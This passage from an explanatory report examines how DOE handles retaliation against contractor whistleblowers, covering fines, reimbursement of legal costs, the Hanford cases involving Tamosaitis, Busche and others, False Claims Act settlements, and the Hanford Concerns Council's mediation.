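Courts have upheld a Part 708 order when a contractor challenged it, but that is different from enforcing an order for an employee. Sue Rice Gossett worked for Safety and Ecology Corporation, which handled radiological safety at DOE's Portsmouth site in Ohio. She stopped work that lacked the right radiological staff, and reported a case of personnel contamination and a shipment without release papers. The company dismissed her. She filed a complaint in January 2001 and won before the hearing officer and on appeal within DOE. The company then asked a federal district court to try the case afresh, and in October 2004 the court ruled for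 DOE.

The company told DOE in March 2005 that it had complied, and Gossett got her job back with back pay and costs. But the court was reviewing the company's challenge, so it did not decide whether an employee can force DOE to act. If the company had ignored the order instead of suing, Gossett would probably have been in the same position as Cornett.

### DOE's power to fine contractors

Gossett's case also produced the first fine for retaliation under DOE's nuclear safety rules. The Atomic Energy Act lets DOE fine contractors it indemnifies if they violate nuclear safety requirements. DOE's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty* (2005) proposed a fine of $55,000. The company had submitted six exhibits to show that it was protecting whistleblowers at Portsmouth, but four described sexual harassment training, and DOE saw no reason to reduce the fine.

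The fine goes to the Treasury, not to the employee, and DOE's enforcement office cannot order restitution for the employee. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Cites Safety and Ecology Corp. for Violating Nuclear Safety Rules* (2005), the company's fine was in addition to what it already owed Gossett.

GAO found only two other enforcement responses to retaliation in the 20 years before its 2016 report. In 2004 DOE sent an enforcement letter, which carries no fine, to the company running the Savannah River Site. The company had reported its own retaliation against an employee who raised safety issues, and the employee had returned to work.

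In 2008 DOE proposed fining Bechtel National $41,250 for retaliating against an employee at Hanford's waste treatment plant who had raised nuclear safety concerns. According to the department's *DOE Cites Bechtel National Inc. for Price-Anderson Violations* (2008), the amount reflected new safety programs and training for managers. DOE had already investigated the employee's concerns and included them in a violation notice to Bechtel the year before, so the employee had evidently been right about at least some of the problems.

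In 1992 DOE announced that retaliation over nuclear safety could itself be a nuclear safety violation. In 2013 it decided that it could not enforce this policy without first putting it into a regulation, after public notice and comment. Officials did not explain to GAO why DOE had considered the policy enforceable in 2005 and 2008.

DOE could still fine contractors under Part 851 for retaliating against employees who reported worker safety problems, such as a broken ladder. Apparently, it could not fine them for retaliating against an employee who reported a flaw in a reactor's safety system.

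GAO urged DOE to act quickly, noting that DOE did not aim to propose a regulation until December 2017. DOE published its proposal in August 2016, a month after GAO's report, and the final rule took effect on January 26, 2017. The Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (2016) added Part 708's ban on retaliation to the nuclear safety requirements enforceable under 10 CFR Part 820, to the extent that a case concerns nuclear safety. The ban was still among those requirements in July 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993).

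Under the 2017 rule, DOE cannot open an investigation until 180 days after the alleged retaliation, by which time the filing deadlines under Part 708 and Section 211 should have passed. If the employee starts a case elsewhere, DOE must suspend its investigation until 60 days after a final decision. It can then proceed if the decision found retaliation, or if the case ended on procedural grounds without a finding that no retaliation occurred. A contractor could therefore be fined even if the employee's complaint was dismissed as late.

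One commenter argued that a fine would punish a contractor twice if the Department of Labor had already ordered a remedy. DOE replied that back pay and reinstatement compensate the employee, while a fine holds the contractor accountable and deters it from retaliating again. This seems right, particularly because an employer that only has to reinstate the employee and provide back pay has little to lose by retaliating. Another commenter wanted DOE to presume that no retaliation had occurred unless an employee had filed a complaint. DOE refused because employees may have many reasons not to file.

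Congress strengthened the legal basis for fines in December 2019. The U.S. Code's *Civil monetary penalties* section now mentions whistleblower regulations in its heading and defines "nuclear safety whistleblower protections" to include Section 4712, Section 211 and other federal rules. The change could matter if DOE lets Part 708 expire. The ban on retaliation that Part 820 refers to would expire too, and DOE might then have to base fines on the protections listed in the statute.

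The statute also limits fines for nonprofit contractors, such as universities. Their total fines cannot exceed the fees they earn under the contract in a year.

### How DOE has used the power since 2017

DOE proposed its largest fine for retaliation ten months after the new rule took effect, but did so under Part 851 rather than the new rule. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, which ran the Savannah River Site, had fired an employee in 2015. In February 2017 the Office of Hearings and Appeals found that the company had violated Section 4712 and ordered it to reinstate and compensate the employee.

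The violation notice (Department of Energy, 2017) describes three concerns that the company's employee concerns program had investigated. One investigation confirmed that the company had retaliated against someone who reported a problem with the maintenance of gloveboxes, sealed enclosures for handling hazardous materials. Managers tried to change that result. In the second case, senior managers identified the employee who had raised the concern and others the program had interviewed. In the third, after a briefing on badly stored chemicals, a senior manager tried to find out who had complained. The events resemble GAO's account of an employee concerns program manager at the site who lost her job in 2015 and alleged that this was partly because she had cooperated with GAO.

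The base penalty was $80,000. DOE multiplied it by four, counting the retaliation and each of the three concerns separately, and proposed a fine of $320,000. The department cited the role of senior management, including a former president of the company. The fine was about 0.003 percent of the value of the company's contract, which the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Savannah River Contractor Fined $320K For Penalizing Worker Who Reported Safety Incident* (2017) put at $9.5 billion.

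The Department of Energy's *Notices of Violation* lists 25 notices from February 2015 to November 2020, and this is the only one for retaliation. So DOE issued no violation notices for retaliation under its newly restored nuclear safety power in almost four years. Good Jobs First, which tracks penalties against companies, lists DOE's largest fines, with entries up to 2021, and classifies only the Savannah River fine as whistleblower retaliation. But the list leaves out fines below about $85,000, so neither the 2005 nor the 2008 fine would have appeared on it.

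The number is low partly because DOE is cautious about when it acts. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2020 Enforcement Activities Overview* (2020) explains that the enforcement office generally waits until another body has found retaliation and the contractor has exhausted every appeal. DOE proposed a fine more than four years after Gossett filed her complaint. Waiting avoids conflicting decisions, but by then the responsible managers may have left and other employees may have decided whether to speak up.

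DOE may also never hear about some cases. Enforcement officials told GAO that they often had no way of knowing about alleged retaliation if the parties settled. The officials had not routinely asked the Department of Labor about complaints from DOE contractor employees, although they were receiving some information by 2016. Contractors had reported their own retaliation in DOE's database only three times, all at one site.

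DOE predicted in 2016 that the new rule would not increase enforcement, because there had been few substantiated cases of retaliation over nuclear safety. But if many employees settle or never complain, the number of substantiated cases is a poor guide to how often contractors retaliate.

DOE can also reduce a contractor's fee, which may cost the contractor more than a fine. In 2020 it withheld about $800,000 from the company running the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, over weak controls on the buildup of nuclear material. That was two and a half times the Savannah River fine, although the Y-12 case didn't involve retaliation. For a worker safety violation, including retaliation, DOE can cut the fee or impose a fine, but not both.

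### Who pays for the lawyers

Most DOE contractors can charge the department for reasonable legal costs, including litigation costs. DOE officials told GAO that they usually reimburse these costs provisionally while a whistleblower complaint is under way. DOE makes a final decision once the case has settled or all appeals have ended.

A federal statute, 42 U.S.C. 5853, generally prohibits DOE from reimbursing legal expenses that a contractor incurs after a ruling against it on the merits. A contractor that loses at a hearing must therefore pay for its own appeal. According to GAO, the statute does not cover expenses incurred before the ruling, so DOE has to decide under the contract whether to recover any it has already reimbursed. Separate restrictions apply to the cost of contesting a government penalty, and DOE told Gossett's employer to keep those costs separate from its other expenses.

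Settlements get easier treatment under Part 708. DOE can reimburse them on the same terms as other legal costs, though a contractor needs DOE's permission to pay $25,000 or more. DOE checks whether the cost is reasonable and allowable under the contract, but does not have to determine whether the contractor retaliated. In 2016, DOE's inspector general reported that the department had reimbursed three whistleblower settlements, totaling more than $1.8 million, without evidence of a proper review afterward.

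The rule is stricter for complaints under Section 4712. DOE cannot reimburse a contractor for a settlement unless the contracting officer, with legal advice, decides that the employee had "very little likelihood" of winning.

Suppose a contractor has dismissed the engineer who reported a faulty shielding door. It could settle early for $200,000 after spending $50,000 on lawyers. Fighting the case to a first decision would cost $300,000 in legal fees, and an appeal would add $100,000. If the engineer won, she would receive $250,000. For simplicity, assume that these figures are the same under both laws, that DOE reimburses everything it is allowed to if the contractor settles or wins, and that the contractor has to pay any award itself.

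| Outcome | Contractor spends | Contractor's own cost after reimbursement |
|---|---|---|
| Settles early under Part 708 | $250,000 | Nothing |
| Settles a credible claim early under Section 4712 | $250,000 | At least $200,000 |
| Wins | $300,000 | Nothing |
| Loses and does not appeal | $550,000 | $250,000, plus any earlier legal fees that DOE disallows |
| Loses, appeals and loses again | $650,000 | $350,000, plus any earlier legal fees that DOE disallows |

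Under Part 708, settling costs the contractor nothing. The contractor can also let the case run for a year at DOE's expense and settle just before the judge rules, which avoids both the award and the bar on reimbursement. By then, the employee might have run out of money and be willing to accept less.

Section 4712 requires the contractor to pay for settling a credible claim, which could encourage it to fight the claim instead. Suppose the engineer has an even chance of winning and DOE advances the contractor's legal fees. If DOE lets the contractor keep that money after a loss, fighting costs the contractor $125,000 on average, less than the $200,000 settlement. If DOE recovers the full $300,000 in fees after a loss, fighting costs $275,000 on average, and the contractor should settle. The settlement rule therefore works much better if DOE is willing to recover the fees it advanced.

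These sums exclude fines, management time and damage to the company's reputation, all of which give contractors some reason to avoid retaliation. A settlement can also protect them from some of these, because in many agreements the company denies wrongdoing and the employee promises not to discuss the case.

DOE justifies reimbursement mainly by its contracts, in which it has agreed to pay the reasonable costs of running its sites. It treats litigation as one of those costs. Reimbursement is fair enough when the complaint is unfounded, since any large employer will face some claims like that. A contractor that had to pay for its own defense would probably demand a higher fee or be slower to dismiss people who deserved it.

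The arrangement is much less fair to employees, many of whom have no lawyer. GAO heard of one contractor that brought its general counsel to informal mediation meetings, which a DOE official thought might intimidate employees. Another official said most lawyers take whistleblower cases for a share of the proceeds. That helps employees who cannot pay in advance, but it reduces what they keep, and lawyers have little reason to take cases likely to bring small awards.

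DOE has good reason to reimburse the legal costs of a contractor that wins. It seems to have less reason to pay to settle a strong Part 708 complaint, since Congress has decided that contractors should generally bear that cost under Section 4712. DOE could apply the same settlement test to both kinds of complaint and recover the legal fees it has advanced whenever a contractor loses.

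## The Hanford retaliation disputes

Employees of Hanford contractors have contested alleged retaliation through federal complaints, lawsuits and mediation. Some won millions of dollars, but the biggest retaliation cases took five to ten years, and several ended in settlements in which the contractor denied wrongdoing.

Workers at Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons from 1943 until about 1987. They left 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, 67 of which have reportedly leaked a total of more than a million gallons. DOE hired Bechtel National to design and build a plant that would mix the waste with molten glass and seal it in steel containers. Bechtel's main subcontractor was URS Energy & Construction. The plant's design called for some parts to run for forty years without maintenance, so a mistake could be very hard to fix once the waste was inside. Bechtel's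 Michael Graham testified that Hanford's waste was more complicated than Savannah River's because it came from five plutonium processes instead of one (Senate Subcommittee on Financial and Contracting Oversight, *Whistleblower Retaliation at the Hanford Nuclear Site*, 2014).

Disputes over whistleblowers at Hanford began before the current rules existed. Edwin Bricker, the process operator whose suit failed in 1991 because federal law did not yet cover DOE's contractors, was part of a larger conflict. Jonathan Brock writes in *Filling in the Holes in Whistleblower Protection Systems* (2013) that by the early 1990s there had been years of public controversy and court battles over whistleblowers at the site.

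### The pipefitters and the underrated valves

In May 1997, a crew of pipefitters working for Fluor refused to install valves rated for 1,975 pounds per square inch on pipes that the company planned to test at 2,235. The crew feared that the valves could cause contamination and injure someone. Fluor laid off the whole crew in June.

The pipefitters complained to OSHA under Section 211, according to the Washington Supreme Court's 2008 opinion in *Brundridge v. Fluor Federal Services, Inc.* The investigator found that Fluor had retaliated, and the company settled and reinstated the pipefitters before a judge heard the case. When they returned in June 1998, Fluor laid off a second group of pipefitters, who later alleged that the company was punishing them for supporting the first. That fall, Fluor laid off the first group again.

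Both groups filed new federal complaints but also sued in state court in 1999. They dropped the federal complaints the next year. Section 211 did not yet let employees take a delayed case to federal court, but they could seek a jury trial in state court.

The jury heard more than a month of testimony in 2005, some of it about how Fluor treated other employees. Lauri Marquardt, an industrial hygienist, testified that her supervisors passed her over for promotion after she complained about fumes from burning paint, and that one of them told her not to sacrifice her career for her ethics. A construction manager testified that he had interrupted a meeting and heard that managers there were trying to identify a caller from a tape of DOE's safety hotline. DOE investigators had found no evidence that anyone had breached the security of the tapes, but the trial judge excluded their report.

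The jury found for all eleven pipefitters and awarded them $4.8 million, or about $437,000 each. Under Washington law, the pipefitters had to show that discouraging employees from raising safety concerns would jeopardize a public policy. Four months after the verdict, the Washington Supreme Court held in another Hanford case, *Korslund v. DynCorp*, that the employees could not meet this test because Section 211 already protected the policy adequately. As the law then stood, the pipefitters would probably have lost on the same ground, but Fluor had told the trial judge it would not dispute the point. In 2008, the court held Fluor to that concession and upheld the award.

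The pipefitters' experience gives good reason to doubt the reasoning in *Korslund*. They had used Section 211, won a favorable finding and returned to work, but Fluor laid them off again within months. Getting a final judgment then took them about ten years.

They were right about the numbers, since the planned test pressure was 13 percent above the valves' rating. The valves might still have held, because manufacturers often allow a margin, but a pipefitter should not have to rely on it.

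### Walter Tamosaitis and the mixing problem

Walter Tamosaitis managed research and technology for URS at the waste treatment plant. Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in his case, *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (2014), takes most of the background from his complaint. He had led a study that identified 28 technical issues with the plant, and the project resolved 27 of them on schedule by October 2009. The last one concerned how to mix the waste in some of the plant's tanks. Without enough mixing, solids could settle at the bottom of a tank and bring together enough plutonium to start a nuclear chain reaction.

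Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to solve the problem. Bechtel wanted to finish by June because it might otherwise lose a $6 million fee. It announced that the issue was closed. Tamosaitis took a list of 50 environmental and safety concerns to a meeting hosted by Bechtel. He also emailed several of the project's consultants, hoping they would oppose the decision. On July 2, 2010, a URS manager took his badge and phone and told him to leave the site immediately.

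Emails from the day before Tamosaitis was removed are unusually clear evidence of why it happened. Someone at DOE wrote that Tamosaitis did not speak for the department and invited the contractor to use the message to "accelerate staffing changes". Bechtel's project director, Frank Russo, forwarded this to Bill Gay, a URS manager, and wrote, "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." Gay replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day.

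URS gave Tamosaitis a basement office away from the site. He had been supervising a $500 million program with 15 to 50 employees, and now he supervised no one. The company offered him other jobs, but they required him to move, and the main one was in another country.

He complained to OSHA on July 30. This was probably a better choice than Part 708, which would have sent his complaint first to the local DOE manager, even though DOE staff had encouraged his removal. But the Department of Labor had not decided the case by September 2011, more than a year later, so he gave notice that he would go to federal court and sued that November.

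### The Safety Board's investigation

Tamosaitis had also written to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the independent body that reviews safety at DOE's defense nuclear sites. The board interviewed 45 witnesses, examined more than 30,000 pages of documents and reported within a year. Its report, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), concluded that the way managers treated dissent could make the plant less safe. The report did not consider whether URS had broken the law.

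The board found a chilled work environment, in which employees hold back concerns for fear of the consequences. Several witnesses testified that raising a safety issue that might add cost or delay would hurt a person's career. Many employees saw Tamosaitis's basement office as a constant reminder of this. A senior safety expert expected to be removed next, and a DOE official confirmed under oath that the fear was justified.

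The existing protections also did little to help. One safety expert testified that employees did not use DOE's local employee concerns program, which lets staff raise complaints outside their chain of command, because they thought the people running it would "bury issues". When URS removed Tamosaitis, its human resources staff showed no concern for the effect on his colleagues or for the company's duties under Part 708.

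The board also gave examples of managers failing to act on technical findings. One concerned how quickly radioactive particles would settle out of the air after an accident. DOE told the project to assume a speed of 1.0 centimeter per second. A Bechtel study in July 2009 found that the right figure for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3. Particles that settle more slowly can travel farther, so DOE's figure could understate the danger to people living nearby. The former head of DOE's local office and its chief of nuclear safety testified that nobody had shown them the study. The chief of nuclear safety later hired a consultant, who found the same range in the fall of 2010.

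In the other example, a report in August 2010 found that plutonium particles in the waste could be larger than the safety analysis assumed. Nobody on the project acted on it until February 2011. The project then preliminarily concluded that it might no longer be able to rule out a nuclear chain reaction in the plant, and the contractor running Hanford's tanks stopped work on the affected tanks.

The board told the Secretary of Energy to take charge of fixing the safety culture, to find out whether other sites had the same problem, and to review Tamosaitis's removal without treating him as an adversary. DOE accepted the recommendation on June 30, 2011, but the board had to ask DOE to clarify its acceptance. DOE sent its plan that December (U.S. Department of Energy, 2011). In July 2019 the board decided that DOE had dealt adequately with the underlying causes, according to ExchangeMonitor's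 *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation* (2019).

The investigation was faster than the retaliation case and led to changes at other sites, but the board could not order URS to give Tamosaitis his job back. Senator Claire McCaskill pointed out at the 2014 hearing that URS laid him off in the fall of 2013, about two weeks after the Secretary signed a memorandum on health and safety.

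### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The federal district court threw out the whole case. In November 2014 the Ninth Circuit revived the claim against Tamosaitis's employer, URS Energy & Construction, but not the claims against DOE or the parent company, URS Corporation. The court amended its opinion in March 2015 but reached the same result for these defendants, according to Justia's *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2015).

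The court held that Tamosaitis could sue a defendant only if it had notice of the complaint, and a chance to respond, for the full year that an employee must wait before going to court. He added DOE to the complaint in December 2010 and sued in November 2011, about five weeks too early to sue DOE. Waiting might not have helped, since other courts have held that employees cannot sue DOE under Section 211 at all.

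His original complaint had also named the wrong company, "URS, Inc.", as his employer. The judges excused the error because URS Energy & Construction had obviously known the complaint was meant for it and had sent OSHA an 18-page defense. The claim against the parent company failed because that company had made clear that it was responding only on the subsidiary's behalf.

URS's main defense was that Bechtel had made the decision. In the district court, URS had accepted that Tamosaitis suffered retaliation for protected activity but denied responsibility for it. Its contract let the customer demand the removal of anyone "incompetent, careless or otherwise objectionable". Berzon thought "otherwise objectionable" referred to the quality of an employee's work, not to legally protected safety complaints. Gay had also admitted that he would not immediately obey a Bechtel order to remove a woman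 because of her sex, which suggested that URS had a choice.

The court held that retaliation is a contributing factor when an employer punishes someone to please a customer it knows has a retaliatory motive, even if the employer feels no hostility itself. This rule is important at DOE sites, where several layers of companies may separate the department from the person who reports a problem. Without it, the prime contractor could say it did not employ the whistleblower, and the subcontractor could say it was only following instructions. The ruling binds federal courts in the western states, including Washington, but not those in South Carolina or Tennessee, where DOE also has large nuclear sites.

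The court held that Tamosaitis had a constitutional right to a jury for his claims for money, even though the statute does not provide one. When the court refused to rehear the case, Fletcher (2015) reported in *Appeals Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case* that, according to Tamosaitis's lawyer, no appeals court had previously confirmed this right for nuclear whistleblowers.

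URS settled the case for $4.1 million in August 2015, almost a year before the trial date and just over five years after it had removed him from the project. AECOM, which had bought URS, said it had settled to avoid the cost and distraction of a lawsuit and strongly disagreed that it had retaliated (ExchangeMonitor, *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement*, 2015).

Bechtel, whose director wrote "Walt is killing us," also denied retaliating. Tamosaitis dropped the company from his federal complaint in 2011 to sue it in state court, where he lost and was awarded nothing. McKay's *Hanford case dismissed* reports that a state appeals court upheld the dismissal, agreeing that his move to a minor post had not cost him wages or damaged his reputation. The Ninth Circuit, however, had evidence that he lost between $30,000 and $100,000 a year in bonuses from 2012.

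### Whether Tamosaitis was right

The Safety Board found that the project already knew about the specific issues Tamosaitis listed and was tracking them. He disagreed with Bechtel about whether those issues had been solved.

Later events suggest that he had a point. By late 2011, Bechtel had stopped construction on key parts of the plant because of technical concerns. Matt Moury, a DOE safety official, told the Senate subcommittee in March 2014 that other people had raised many of the same issues as Tamosaitis and Donna Busche, a URS safety manager, and that work on them was continuing. He did not single out mixing, but this evidence is hard to reconcile with the confidence Bechtel showed in June 2010.

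Bechtel's best argument for pressing ahead was that the waste was sitting in failing tanks, so, as Graham told the senators, "the real risk is in doing nothing". The argument is serious, because an engineer who always wants three more months could leave the waste in the ground for years, and somebody has to decide when a design is good enough. But it is a reason to overrule Tamosaitis, not to remove him from the project.

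DOE's witnesses accepted some of the criticism. Bill Eckroade, from DOE's health and safety office, said the department had experienced an "awakening" about safety culture after Tamosaitis lost his position. Moury said DOE had not been good at telling people what happened to the concerns they raised. He said the department had since put new leaders in place at Hanford, strengthened the employee concerns program, and trained more than 1,800 senior managers across the department and its contractors.

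### Donna Busche and the missing emails

Busche ran environmental and nuclear safety at the plant for URS. According to McCaskill, Busche said the project had ignored basic principles of nuclear safety since construction began. Before her dismissal, she filed two complaints with the Department of Labor, sued Bechtel and URS, and went several times to DOE's employee concerns program in Washington, D.C. ExchangeMonitor (2014) reported that her second labor complaint, filed in the fall of 2013, contained more than 30 allegations.

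URS fired her on February 18, 2014. She said the company cited "unprofessional conduct" but gave no details. James Taylor, the URS executive who made the decision, had been in his job for about eight weeks when he testified in March. He told the senators that other employees had complained about her behavior through the company's employee concerns program, that an investigation had confirmed the complaints, and that her safety concerns had nothing to do with the firing.

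The contract listed Busche as one of the project's key personnel. McCaskill said this meant URS could not fire her without DOE's approval. Graham understood that no approval was necessary if the dismissal was for cause. Taylor had warned his DOE counterpart of severe allegations against her, but he did not tell DOE about the dismissal until afterward. Bechtel said URS had told it about the dismissal in advance and had made the decision alone.

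If Graham was right, the requirement gave whistleblowers little protection, since an employer can nearly always call a dismissal "for cause". McCaskill suggested that a contractor that fires key staff without telling DOE should pay all its own legal costs. Moury called this an interesting concept. None of the witnesses knew how much DOE had advanced for legal fees in the two cases.

DOE asked its inspector general to investigate. The resulting report, *Issues Pertaining to the Termination of Ms. Donna Busche, a Contractor Employee* (2014), reached no conclusion because Bechtel had withheld 235 documents and URS 4,305. A spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity that the withheld documents included emails from shortly before Busche's dismissal that mentioned her.

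Both companies said the documents were confidential communications with their lawyers or work prepared for litigation, and that giving them to the inspector general might require giving them to Busche too. URS also decided on its own that 2,754 of its documents were irrelevant, and later agreed to provide access to some of them. The contracts required both companies to hand over even legally privileged documents for a government audit, but the companies' lawyers considered these clauses too broad to enforce.

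Bechtel (2014) said it had gone "above and beyond" in cooperating and that the inspector general had refused its offer of access on terms that would preserve its legal protections. URS said Busche's claim had no merit, according to ExchangeMonitor (2014).

A company needs to speak frankly to its lawyers when it expects a lawsuit, but URS and Bechtel had agreed to the audit clauses, and the government was paying for the project. The standoff exposed a weakness in Section 4712, under which an investigation by the inspector general takes the place of a hearing. If a contractor can withhold the most important emails, the inspector general may have nothing to report, and the employee will have to sue before a judge can decide whether the emails are privileged.

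Busche later asked to temporarily drop her federal suit against URS, Cascade PBS reported, so it is hard to say whether URS would have fired her anyway. When McCaskill asked about Busche's technical concerns, Graham declined to call any of them irrational and said that the project was formally tracking all of them.

### What the False Claims Act added

In February 2012, Tamosaitis, Busche and a colleague, Gary Brunson, had also sued Bechtel and URS under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false bills and keep part of the money recovered. The court kept the complaint secret while the government investigated, so the plaintiffs could not discuss it.

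In November 2016, Bechtel and AECOM agreed to pay $125 million to settle government allegations that they had charged DOE for materials, piping, waste vessels and testing that did not meet nuclear quality standards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Lawsuit Against Energy Department Contractors for Knowingly Mischarging Costs*. *BNI and URS to Pay $125 Million Resolving Alleged False Claims*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Washington, says that the alleged false billing lasted from 2001 to 2013 and that some of the testing was meant to resolve technical questions about the design.

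The government also alleged that Bechtel illegally used federal money to lobby Congress. Its lobbyists allegedly told members of Congress that concerns the Safety Board raised in 2009 were not very significant, and tried to secure another $50 million for the project in 2011. If the allegations are true, DOE was unknowingly paying to undermine the only independent federal agency with technical oversight of the plant.

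Both companies denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether they were liable. Bechtel paid $67.5 million and AECOM $57.5 million, according to Construction Dive. The government had not yet set the whistleblowers' share. The law firm Mehri & Skalet's *AECOM & Betchel Nuclear Cleanup Whistleblowers* explains that a whistleblower generally receives 15 to 25 percent when the government joins a successful case. That would be about $19 million to $31 million of the combined $125 million, compared with the $4.1 million Tamosaitis received for losing his position.

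The False Claims Act covers the contractor's original misconduct, whereas Section 211 and Part 708 cover retaliation against the employee. An employee who has suffered no retaliation can therefore sue over false bills. Whistleblowers can also sue a company that never employed them. Bechtel paid more than half of the 2016 settlement, although it had never employed Tamosaitis or Busche. The FBI and the inspector general investigated the allegations, which no employee could afford to do alone.

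The act is much less useful for a disagreement about safety, because the employee has to show that the contractor knowingly made a false claim for money. An engineer who thinks that an honest colleague has designed a dangerous tank has no case under it. The government joined only part of the 2012 lawsuit, adopting the allegations about quality standards and lobbying. The secrecy is another drawback, because other employees may not learn for years that someone has reported a serious problem.

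Later Hanford settlements had even less to do with safety. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Washington, Bechtel and AECOM agreed in 2020 to pay $57.75 million over claims that managers knew of inflated labor hours at the plant and failed to prevent them. OPB (2020) reported that four whistleblowers shared $13.7 million and that the companies accepted an independent monitor for three years and would owe another $10 million if they broke the terms. The four had also sued their employers for retaliation and settled on confidential terms. In June 2025, another contractor's alleged timecard fraud at Hanford led to a $6.5 million settlement, according to Mehri & Skalet's *$6.5 Million Settlement Reached in Whistleblower Case* (2025).

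The act has worked well for timesheet fraud, probably because a lawyer can compare the hours billed with the hours worked. Proving that a company knew its tank design was unsafe is much harder, so an employee at Hanford could expect a larger reward for reporting padded hours than for reporting a possible explosion.

### Smaller cases under Section 211

Shelly Doss was an environmental specialist at Hanford's tank farms, the groups of underground tanks that hold the site's waste. Washington River Protection Solutions, which ran the farms, fired her in October 2011 after she repeatedly reported safety, permit and record-keeping violations. It later advertised her old job and refused to rehire her.

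In August 2014, almost three years after the dismissal, OSHA ordered the company to reinstate her, although the statute allows only 30 days for an investigation. The U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA orders Hanford nuclear facility contractor to reinstate worker*, which does not name her, lists $185,949 in lost pay, $24,380 in compensatory damages and $10,000 in exemplary damages. Exemplary damages are punitive damages, so it is unclear whether OSHA could award them under Section 211.

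Both sides asked for a review by an administrative law judge, according to Hanford Challenge (2023), the advocacy group that represented Doss. HeraldNet's *Hanford whistleblower settles with contractor* reported that they then settled in 2015 on undisclosed terms. OSHA had accepted Doss's account, but because of the settlement, no judge ruled on it.

Bechtel laid off Walter Ford, a millwright at the waste treatment plant, in November 2011. The Department of Labor did not issue its preliminary findings until August 2015. It found that Ford's whistleblowing had contributed to the layoff and that managers had scrutinized him more harshly than his colleagues. But Bechtel was cutting staff because it had stopped building parts of the plant, and the department concluded that Ford would have lost his job within a few months anyway. It ordered Bechtel to pay him $25,000 plus back pay up to March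 2012, or about $20,000 before subtracting his earnings elsewhere, but did not order the company to rehire him. Bechtel disagreed with the findings and said a full review would clear it.

Ford's case shows how timing affects the remedy. The department could accept that Bechtel had retaliated against him and still award him less than five months' pay. An employer that expects layoffs can punish a whistleblower quite cheaply by laying him off in the first round.

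Two technology contractors were more successful, winning more than $216,000 after a six-day trial, according to 610 KONA, a local radio station. They said they had lost their jobs for warning that a new electronic medical records system was unsafe and ineffective. The system mattered because employees with beryllium disease, a lung condition, must not work in areas contaminated with the metal. The system crashed several times, and an outside agency later recommended replacing it, so the contractors' warnings were probably right.

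In 2017, Julie Atwood won a unanimous jury verdict against Mission Support Alliance, another Hanford contractor, for retaliation. Two of three appeals judges overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial, according to *2020 JUSTICE IS DELAYED FOR ANOTHER YEAR FOR MSA WHISTLEBLOWER JULIE ATWOOD* (2020), by the Sheridan Law Firm, which represented her. Her lawyers asked the state's supreme court to restore the verdict.

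### The Hanford Concerns Council

Long before most of these cases, some people at Hanford had concluded that lawsuits were a poor way to settle safety disputes. In 1992 Christine Gregoire, then head of Washington State's environmental agency, asked the University of Washington to study how the site handled whistleblowers. The study led to a mediation body, the Hanford Joint Council, in 1994.

The council had three senior managers from contractors, one former whistleblower, and two neutral members with experience resolving conflicts. The company had promised to carry out any recommendation the members all agreed on. The council could hire its own medical and technical experts and had quick access to the companies' presidents.

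Nearly 100 employees contacted the Joint Council, which took 40 cases and resolved all of them at an average cost of $62,000, according to the University of Washington. The council estimated in its final report that most federal whistleblower cases cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. The arrangement ended in 2003, when Fluor Hanford withdrew and said it would invest in internal safety programs instead. Fluor was still fighting the pipefitters in court at the time.

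A successor, the Hanford Concerns Council, later took over. Brock, its first chairman, explains how it works. The council reviews each complaint to decide whether it can help. If it accepts the case, it tries to freeze the dispute so that nobody makes it worse. Members from the company and from advocacy groups then investigate together and recommend a solution, which can address both the hazard and the employee's career. The employee keeps the right to go to court if mediation fails.

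The council's process is very different from a Section 211 case, in which the judge decides whether the employer retaliated but not technical questions such as how to mix the waste. A company may also find it easier to fix a problem if it does not have to admit guilt. The council has sometimes helped employees accept that a hazard was less serious than they had thought. Curtis Hall, the technician who spent two years on an unsuccessful Part 708 complaint about a switch and algae, might have benefited from such a process.

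By about 2013, the two councils had received around 140 cases over sixteen years. They accepted about half and, according to Brock, resolved all of those. A case was resolved when the council's members, the employer and the employee had all accepted the recommendation.

The council's record is impressive but less conclusive than it sounds. Brock helped design the system and ran it, and he drew his figures from his own observation and the council's internal records. Companies joined voluntarily, and the council chose which cases to accept, so the disputes it handled may have been easier to settle than those that went to court. It also accepted only about four cases a year, at a site with thousands of workers.

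The councils' confidentiality probably made companies more willing to compromise, but it also meant that other employees might never learn that a colleague had raised a concern and kept their job. In its final report, the Joint Council complained that middle managers had sometimes breached this confidentiality by revealing an employee's identity, and that company lawyers had caused needless delays.

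The Concerns Council's charter limited it to workplace and environmental safety and health. It did not handle disclosures about money or classified information, so employees who reported inflated timesheets had to go elsewhere. Its greatest weakness was that it depended on the contractors' consent. Fluor's departure had been enough to close the first version, and the contractors least willing to listen to their employees were presumably also the least likely to join. DOE approved the council's charter and could have addressed this weakness by making participation a condition of its Hanford contracts.

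## How complaints have turned out

Few employees of DOE contractors file Part 708 complaints, and in recent years most whose cases ended in a published decision have lost. This is weak evidence of how often contractors retaliate, because employers settle some complaints privately and some employees never file one.

### Part 708 complaints since 2016

Each year, DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals counts the employees with whistleblower cases before it. Its *Annual Report 2020* (2021) gives the figures for fiscal years 2016 to 2020, and the office published the later figures in 2024.

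| Fiscal year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 12 | 14 | 14 | 6 | 13 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

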